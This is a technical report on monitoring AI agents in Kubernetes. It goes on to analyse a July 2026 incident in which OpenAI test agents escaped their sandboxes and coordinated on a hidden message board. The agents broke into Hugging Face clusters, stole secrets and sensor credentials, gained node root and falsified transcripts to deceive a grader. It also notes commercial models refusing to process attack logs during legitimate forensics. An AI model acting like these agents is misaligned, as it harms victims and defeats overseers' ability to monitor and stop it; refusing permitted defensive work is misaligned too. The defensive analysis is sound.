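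Upwind, a commercial security company, documents a sensor that accepts gVisor's event stream. The sensor converts these events into the same structure as its eBPF events, so both go through the same analysis. It detects new sandboxes and starts tracing each one automatically. gVisor support is off by default and needs a special version of the sensor's image.

Upwind's sample configuration contains trace points only for `clone` and `execve`, so the running example would produce events for Bash and Python but not for the token read or the connection to the API server. A team would have to add trace points for those. It could also write its own receiver, because the stream uses Protocol Buffers, a message format with libraries in many programming languages.

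### Sensors inside virtual machines

Kata Containers and similar systems need a different remedy because the complete record of a pod's processes exists only in the guest kernel, inside the virtual machine. A team can run a sensor there. GKE's microVMs allow privileged containers, whose root access extends only to the guest, so an eBPF sensor could in principle load its programs without access to the node. Before choosing this design, a team should check that the guest kernel has the eBPF features the sensor needs.

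Running sensors inside the microVMs requires one per pod instead of one per node. According to Google Cloud, each microVM adds a quarter of a processor core and 130 MiB of memory, so 30 agent pods would add 7.5 cores and about 3.8 GiB, not counting the sensors. Each sensor would also share a kernel with the agent it monitors. If the agent gained root in the guest outside its own container, it could tamper with the sensor.

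Network monitoring from the node still works at the pod level. Google Cloud notes that socket-tracing tools can access only the network interfaces attached to the microVM. Such a tool on the node could record that the sales-report pod contacted the API server, but not that Python opened the connection.

This also affects a common detection rule, recommended by InfoQ, that raises an alert whenever a container contacts the cloud metadata service. The rule relies on Falco recording the container's connection on the node's kernel, but a connection from a microVM starts in the guest. GKE prevents gVisor pods from reaching the node's metadata but doesn't block microVM pods. Google Cloud advises administrators to block that traffic with a network policy, which is better protection than an alert.

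### Serverless nodes and managed clusters

Companies usually install a kernel sensor as a DaemonSet, a Kubernetes object that runs one copy of a pod on every node. The sensor's pod needs privileged access to the node. On a serverless node, the cloud provider controls the machine and doesn't grant that access.

Each large cloud provider sells its own runtime monitoring, but none of them covers every place where an agent might run.

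| Service | What its runtime monitoring covers | Documented or reported gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon GuardDuty | EKS (Amazon's managed Kubernetes) on EC2 machines and in Auto Mode | EKS on Fargate, EKS Hybrid Nodes |
| Google Container Threat Detection | GKE nodes that use Google's Container-Optimized OS | Nodes with GKE Sandbox |
| Google Cloud Run Threat Detection | Cloud Run's second-generation environment | The first-generation environment |
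| Microsoft Defender for Containers | Linux nodes with a supported operating system, kernel 5.4 or later and Microsoft's sensor | Processes on Windows nodes |

GuardDuty's runtime monitoring covers only some uses of Fargate, Amazon's service for running containers without managing machines. AWS's *Prerequisites for Amazon EKS cluster support* excludes Kubernetes clusters on EKS that run on Fargate. *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring* includes Fargate when a customer uses ECS, Amazon's own container system, instead of Kubernetes. *GuardDuty Managed Instances Support* lists managed instances for ECS and Lambda as unsupported. A team therefore has to check whether GuardDuty covers its exact combination of services.

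The GKE Sandbox gap is more of a problem because the affected pods are often the ones running agents. Hirschberg reported in April 2026 that Google's documentation listed Container Threat Detection as incompatible with GKE Sandbox, while the security dashboard still showed the service as enabled for the organisation. A customer who followed Google's tutorial for deploying agents securely would lose this monitoring on the sandboxed nodes where the agents run. Operators can check whether alerts still arrive by running a harmless test action in a sandboxed pod.

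GKE Autopilot, in which Google manages the nodes, restricts sensors but doesn't rule them out. According to Hirschberg, it rejects privileged pods by default, but since GKE 1.35 eligible customers can admit a sensor by installing a partner's allowlist or writing their own. Containers can normally read only one directory on the node, `/var/log`, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Autopilot security measures*. Upwind's gVisor socket is in a different directory by default, so its sensor would also need an exception to this restriction. Upwind offers a network connection for when a container can't reach the socket.

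Several vendors put the sensor beside or inside the application where there is no node access. Trend Micro lists runtime monitoring for EKS on Fargate, and Wiz's *Introducing Runtime Threat Detection for Google Cloud Run* describes a sensor that records process executions and system calls from inside the container. Such a sensor is much better than having no process events, but a program that gains root in the container may be able to stop it.

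Logs of API requests remain available on serverless platforms. Google Cloud's *Use Cloud Run Threat Detection* limits the runtime detectors to the second-generation execution environment. Google also has detectors that don't depend on the execution environment, which read the organisation's logs for attacks on the service's control plane (Google Cloud, *Cloud Run Threat Detection overview*). Similarly, Microsoft's Defender plan includes detection from Kubernetes audit logs but requires a sensor to detect threats inside containers. A customer who buys the plan but doesn't install the sensor will receive alerts about API requests and none about processes.

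Even on a supported node, some signals may be missing:

- GuardDuty can't produce its runtime findings about DNS on nodes with Linux 6.1, according to AWS.
- Google turns off 13 of Container Threat Detection's detectors by default. They include the one for access to sensitive files on nodes, because monitoring file operations can slow down busy workloads.
- Container Threat Detection may omit a container's details if Kubernetes doesn't supply them in time.

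Google's service also stores a finding when it detects an incident but keeps no permanent copy of other events. In the running example, if the model classified `report.py` as harmless, an investigator who discovered the theft a week later would find no record of the script in the service. A separate sensor with its own log would record those events, but Google recommends against running other security detection tools in the same cluster because they can make its service malfunction, so a customer may have to choose between Google's detectors and a full history of process events.

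### Isolation at the cost of visibility

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but it also reduces what a node sensor can record about the agent. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of misuse.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include a strong example of how isolation can protect monitoring as well as the host. In July 2026, Google warned about Fragnesia, a Linux kernel flaw that let an ordinary user become root on the host. It affected GKE Standard clusters with Ubuntu nodes, but not clusters using GKE Sandbox. On an affected node, an agent that escaped from an ordinary container could also have gained control of the sensor monitoring every other pod.

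Isolation would have helped much less in the running example, because the altered script never attacked the kernel and the API server would have returned the Secrets to a sandboxed pod too. Google Cloud notes that code in a sandbox may still reach databases, APIs and other containers, each of which needs its own protection. If the team had run the pod in gVisor without using gVisor's event stream, it would have lost the process, file and connection events from its sensor and gained no protection against this theft.

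An agent that runs unreviewed code should still be in a sandbox. Losing process events makes an investigation harder, but an escape can expose every workload on the node. For an agent that runs a few known programs, it makes more sense to reduce its permissions first and then decide whether the extra isolation is worth the lost events.

A company can also split the work between two pods, running the agent's own loop in an ordinary container with a node sensor and only the code that the model writes in a sandbox. Hirschberg describes Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes feature that creates single-container environments for such code, with gVisor as the default on GKE. The sandbox pod needs no service-account token. If `report.py` had run in a pod without one, it couldn't have used the agent's identity to list the Secrets, but it would have needed another way to get its database password.

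When an agent sends code to a separate sandbox pod, the telemetry still includes process events for the agent's main program and a tool-call record of the code sent. Process lineage doesn't extend from one pod to the other, so the agent's software should record the sandbox pod's name with each call.

### Control of the node

A kernel sensor can withstand an attacker who has root only inside an ordinary container. But an attacker with root on the node, which agents gained at OpenAI in July 2026, can control the kernel. They can then stop the sensor's eBPF programs or its main program, alter the events that pass between them, or create false ones. A second sensor on the node doesn't solve this, because it would rely on the same kernel.

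The intruder can also read the tokens of other pods on the node. The API server's audit log remains intact because the API server runs elsewhere, but an entry that names a pod's account no longer shows that the pod made the request. Investigators have to assume the intruder could have used any account with a token on that node.

Records are much safer once they have left the node. InfoQ warns that attackers can delete evidence of an action before its log is shipped. Suppose a sensor sends its records once a minute and an intruder takes control of the node 40 seconds after the last batch. The intruder could delete those 40 seconds of records, which probably include the escape. If the sensor sends records every second, at most about one second of records is at risk, as long as the network keeps up.

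The receiving system must let the node add records without letting it change or delete old ones. Otherwise, the intruder could use the sensor's credentials to erase the copies as well. The receiving system should also raise an alert when a node stops sending records. A crash or network fault can also stop the records, but either one leaves the node unmonitored and needs attention.

Collecting different records by different routes helps. Microsoft sends runtime events from each node to its cloud service and separately collects Kubernetes audit logs from the cloud provider's logging service, so an intruder who stops the first route doesn't automatically stop the second. Flow logs from the cloud network and a gateway's record of model traffic are similarly independent if other machines produce them.

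Preventing control of the node is better still. InfoQ advises companies to confine privileged pods to a security namespace and limit which accounts can deploy them. An agent that could create a privileged pod could reach the node's sensor without exploiting any flaw.

### Coverage by place of execution

The table assumes that a team has turned on content in tool-call records, file and connection events in its sensor, Kubernetes and cloud audit logs, and flow logs. "Full" means that the source can record its usual kind of information there, apart from lost events, though the record may not explain why the action happened. Connections may be encrypted, and work that an agent schedules for later can be hard to link to the original tool call.

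A team can check the process-events column on its own cluster. Falco's event generator can now run a list of actions, such as opening a sensitive file or starting a chain of processes, and report whether the expected rule fired. Running the same list in each kind of pod would show where Falco receives no events.

| Place of execution | Tool-call records | Process events | Audit logs | Network records |
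|---|---|---|---|---|
| New process in an ordinary container | Full: command and result | Full: the node's kernel handles the execution | Full: the API server logs each request | Full: destination, time and volume |
| Code in a running interpreter | Full: the code is the argument | Partial: file opens and connections, but no new execution | Full: requests look the same to the API server | Full: connections still leave the pod |
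| Remote MCP server run by the company | Full: agent and server can both log the call | Partial: needs a sensor on that server | Partial: only requests to the company's cluster or cloud | Partial: needs records from the server's network too |
| Remote MCP server run by others | Partial: request and reply only | None: the customer can't install a sensor | Partial: only requests to the company's cluster or cloud | Partial: only the connection to the server |
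| Model provider's hosted sandbox | Partial: only what the provider reports | None: no process starts in the cluster | Partial: only requests to the company's cluster or cloud | Partial: only the connection to the provider |
| gVisor sandbox | Full: the agent's software logs as usual | Partial: needs gVisor's stream and a sensor that accepts it | Full: the API server is outside the sandbox | Full: the network can record the pod's traffic |
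| Kata Containers or another microVM | Full: the agent's software logs as usual | Partial: needs a sensor in the guest | Full: the API server is outside the virtual machine | Full: the network can record the pod's traffic |
| Serverless node, such as EKS on Fargate | Full: the agent's software logs as usual | Partial: needs a sensor inside the pod | Full: the API server is on another machine | Full: the cloud network can record the pod's traffic |
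| Node under an intruder's control | Partial: copies sent earlier and a gateway's own log | Partial: reliable only for events sent before the takeover | Partial: requests are logged, but the account may be stolen | Partial: reliable only if recorded outside the node |

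## What the telemetry showed in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into production Kubernetes clusters at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of the agents' tool calls and reasoning, while Hugging Face had records from the pods, nodes and services that the agents attacked. Monitoring at both companies raised alarms, but people were slow to act on them.

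### From a test environment to production clusters

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events in UTC. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work and ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The sandboxes could contact Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages, where OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 8 July, two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet and set up a new message board there.

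Some agents suspected that Hugging Face stored material about the test. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they attacked the service that processes uploaded datasets. At 04:38 a production worker returned its configuration, including credentials, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a worker. Agents ran code on 41 workers, gained root on at least one production node and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

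Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion three days later without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to triage security telemetry. The software combined several signals, each ambiguous by itself, and identified them as signs of a compromise. *The agent was cheating on a test*, the security company Anzenna's reading of the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, says the sources included live runtime analysis and Hugging Face's SIEM, a system that collects logs from many places and searches them.

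The alert didn't page the on-call team because it didn't have critical priority, and Hugging Face acknowledged that it lost valuable response time as a result, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* instead blames a lack of correlation between the signals. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's own disclosure, which says correlation exposed the attack.

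The date of the alert is uncertain. The disclosure of Thursday 16 July dates the detection only to "earlier this week", and Anzenna notes that the later timeline doesn't include the time of the alert. The response was probably under way by Monday 13 July, because the last recovered action, at 14:14 that day, came after staff had cut network access. The alert could have fired earlier. Hugging Face now promises to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert may have waited over the weekend.

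The agents did most of the damage on Saturday 11 July. According to the times noze reports, they ran their first command at 16:07, created a privileged pod 3 hours and 46 minutes later, and gained administrator access to several clusters 6 hours and 36 minutes after the first command. An alert that nobody read until Monday morning would have come too late to prevent either step. About 58 hours passed between the first leaked credentials and the last recovered action.

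ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face now raises critical alerts for certain patterns of behaviour and has new tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

### Which records held strong evidence

The published accounts name the kinds of tools that produced the first signals, but not the individual events. Anzenna suggests four events that a team could have detected without understanding the agents' code:

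- Somebody used a node's cloud credentials from an outside address.
- Devices joined the company's private network 181 times with the same key.
- A program requested tokens for service accounts that weren't its own.
- A program created a privileged pod.

The Kubernetes audit log can record the token requests and the new pod. Use of the node's credentials would appear in the cloud provider's log, and the devices would appear in the private network's own log. But Anzenna chose these events after reading the timeline, and Elastic also knew the stages of the attack when it matched them to its existing rules. These comparisons show where a rule could have fired, but not whether anyone would have noticed.

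Even the 181 devices are less clear evidence of misuse than they seem, because the key carried a label for automated software builds, which can legitimately add many short-lived machines to a network. A rule would have to compare the number of devices with the key's normal use.

Process events were also ambiguous. Miggo's *An autonomous agent ran 17,600 actions against Hugging Face* notes that data-processing workers regularly start shells to run converters and helper scripts. Miggo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that traces such shells back to the application code that started them, but the argument is consistent with the difficulty of writing shell rules for agents. Miggo also counts 2,911 direct command executions among the roughly 17,600 recovered actions, about one in six, so process-execution events alone would have given a very incomplete account.

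Failed requests may have been a better signal. The cloud account's permissions blocked every request that would have changed something, and two attempts to connect to the main production database timed out. OpenAI reports that one agent also tried and failed to list Kubernetes Secrets with a node's credentials. These agents kept testing the limits of their access, whereas the agents in the AISI incident mostly used access they already had.

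Counting Secret reads would have understated the theft. According to Anzenna, one Secret contained 136 keys, including the private-network key and the credential that gave administrator access to other clusters. A single `get` request could expose them all, so a team needs to know which of its Secrets matter most before it sets an alert threshold.

Hugging Face's first scan of the logs for exposed credentials found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded most of the data. Replacing only the credentials found in that scan would have left the agents with many usable ones. Hugging Face replaced credentials even for clusters that the agents hadn't directly accessed.

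Network flow logs showed no sign of a large transfer from an internal database that the agents had read. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this finding covers only the logs that Hugging Face reviewed and doesn't prove that nothing left its systems. OpenAI's report supports this caution because it describes agents downloading the four code repositories and a 731 MB private file by other routes.

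### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from evidence that investigators assembled afterwards. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary. The agents had taken over a code-running sandbox belonging to a customer of another company and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. It converted them into shell commands and other actions, then matched those with its own records from nodes, pods and its API.

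The result was about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. They were unevenly spread over five days, according to noze:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on internal systems |
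| 13 July | 1,130 | Removing data and trying to keep access |

According to Anzenna, the 4,914 actions of the first two days all took place outside Hugging Face, so no sensor there could have recorded them. Some of the later actions also ran on the outside sandbox. Dividing the number of alerts by the total of 17,600 actions would therefore give a meaningless detection rate. That total also includes only the actions that investigators recovered, so the real number could be higher.

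Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs, which it says took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. By 16 July, three days after cutting off the agents, it had analysed more than 17,000 events. A security team that plans to investigate this way should test its model on attack data beforehand.

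The available records limited the reconstruction. Hugging Face's summary describes "the agent" and concludes that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to the agents' transcripts and found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents' observed actions had not revealed this purpose.

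The companies' records also differ on the extent of the intrusion. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one production node, while Hugging Face found privileged workloads on 11. The figures are compatible, but a team with only OpenAI's records might have rebuilt too few machines.

Hugging Face was fortunate to obtain the agents' logs. A victim normally has only its own records, and an attacker's rented server may be gone before anyone looks for it.

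### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn how significant the communication was.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can contact. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had correctly identified the source of the alert, so better telemetry might not have changed the decision.

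Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before that alert. They then used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise only during the recovery on 5 July, about nine days after the agents gained access. An alert on new administrator accounts could have caught the compromise within minutes.

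OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed shared credentials and blocked the paths the agents had used. It resumed the security tests on 7 July. The agents found another route and were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The response had fixed specific flaws, but its leaders did not yet understand that separate agents were cooperating.

The records from after the rebuild show further signs of misuse. On 6 July, the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, about 35 hours before another attempt succeeded. On 9 July, network controls blocked an agent that had gained root in the virtual machine containing its sandbox, but the agent then bypassed them. OpenAI's report mentions no alert for the rejected attempts or the block.

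OpenAI's technical report states that some of these missed warnings could have led to an earlier response, while the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that they should have.

### The alert of 19 July

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came more than eight days after the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials. It concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. After leaving Hugging Face, agents had continued to attack Artifactory and the cluster around it, and a monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related API calls by roles associated with the server. OpenAI's report gives these times for what followed:

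- **12:03:** The monitoring tool raises the alert.
- **14:43:** Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.
- **15:59:** Agents gain root on a Kubernetes node.
- **16:35:** Agents create a privileged pod and try to mount a copy of a node's disk. A second pod succeeds shortly afterwards.
- **17:37:** Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.

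The alert came before the agents read the secrets or took control of the node, but no one started to stop them for 5 hours and 34 minutes. If responders had ended the runs within two and a half hours, they might have prevented the agents from doing either.

OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the stolen sensor credentials or disabled any monitoring. Depending on their permissions, such credentials may let an intruder send false records or change a sensor's settings. The agents also had root on the node from 15:59, which made any sensor there unreliable.

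At 17:11, before responders began stopping the runs, someone deleted pods and storage volumes that the agents had created. OpenAI's table of events doesn't list who deleted them. A responder who listed the cluster's pods after that would not have found the deleted ones, but an audit log stored elsewhere could still contain records of their creation and deletion.

The two companies' security teams connected the activity to Hugging Face by comparing notes, after neither company's monitoring had made the link. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI wanted the credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the account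 holding the files in its own investigation.

### OpenAI's changes to detection

OpenAI plans a common baseline of identity, network and cluster management monitoring for its research systems, and more sensors on individual machines. It is adding decoys that should trigger an alert if an agent touches them, and automated tests of whether its controls work. It also wants its security controls to be independent, so that an agent that defeats one still has to defeat the others.

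Some of these measures interfere with others. OpenAI now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code, but these hide processes from sensors on the node, so OpenAI would also need sensors inside the sandboxes.

OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. It already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

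That estimate is encouraging, but it comes from a test on known events. OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the same incident, and it reports no false-alarm rate. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which the response to the port-sweep alert shows wasn't certain.

A new rule addresses that problem. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had paged someone immediately, the runs would have stopped at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule will also interrupt some harmless tests, but this is much less disruptive for a research experiment than for a production service.

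### When agents can alter their own records

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. In the cases they examined, the agents were trying to deceive the test's automated grader, not human investigators. A security monitor that relied on the same transcripts could still have read false entries.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, but Wijk and colleagues describe altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may be about different copies of the logs. Until that is clear, it is unwise to assume the monitoring copy is always reliable.

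A defender therefore needs a separate record to check the transcript against. If the transcript contains a command but a kernel sensor has no matching process, either record may be wrong. The sensor must also be beyond the agent's control. In this incident, a sensor in the virtual machine around the sandbox would not always have met that requirement, because agents gained root there.

Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had managed to change earlier entries by 13 July. That is another reason to send each entry to separate storage immediately. The finding is only partly reassuring, because successful changes would be hard to find afterwards.

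### Limits of the investigations

The 7% figure comes from at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The true share in these transcripts is probably higher, because the language model that searched them missed some falsification that the investigators knew about. The rate among agents in general could be lower, because the transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

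The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their data was missing a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their review ended with the events of 13 July, so it doesn't cover the alert six days later.

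Hugging Face's timeline is the victim's own account, and noze noted in July that no independent forensic team had confirmed it. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. The Hugging Face and OpenAI reports agree on the broad sequence of events, which is some reassurance because the two companies started from different records.

### An unusual attacker

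The incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do something similar. OpenAI had removed safeguards, and the main model was an internal one trained to be highly persistent. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in production, which reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

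The case is also an imperfect test of how well a company can monitor its own agents. Hugging Face was defending data-processing workers against outsiders and had no records of their tool calls until it recovered the logs. A company that runs agents in its own cluster should have those records from the start, but it would have more trouble separating malicious commands from the agents' normal work.

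The delays are more likely to recur elsewhere because their causes can arise with any attacker: an alert with the wrong priority, warnings that didn't reach the right people and tests that nobody stopped. Each hour of delay was more harmful because hundreds of agents were working at once.

The table separates signals that people or monitoring tools noticed at the time from evidence that investigators reconstructed later.

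| Signal | When noticed | What it showed | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff observation at OpenAI, late May | Live | Message-board use and forbidden internet access | About six weeks before the intrusion, with no effective escalation | OpenAI |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | Live | An ExploitGym run probing the internal network | One day after agents gained administrator access, but the run continued | OpenAI |
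| Artifactory outage and alert, 4–5 July | Live | An administrator-level compromise | About nine days after it began | OpenAI |
| Combined security signals at Hugging Face | Live | A compromise of production systems | Alert time unpublished, with access cut within about 58 hours of the first leak | Hugging Face |
| Identity-related API calls at OpenAI, 19 July | Live | Misuse of Artifactory's roles | Over eight days after the first leak, then 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping the runs | OpenAI |
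| Agents' sandbox logs matched to platform logs | Reconstructed | About 17,600 actions | Over 17,000 events analysed within three days of the cutoff | Schneier |
| Agents' reasoning | Reconstructed | Plans to attack outside systems | Monitoring was off, but might have paged staff over a day before the breach | OpenAI |
| Transcripts and message board | Reconstructed | About 700 agents in the attack, and some falsified records | Published about six weeks after the cutoff | Wijk and colleagues |
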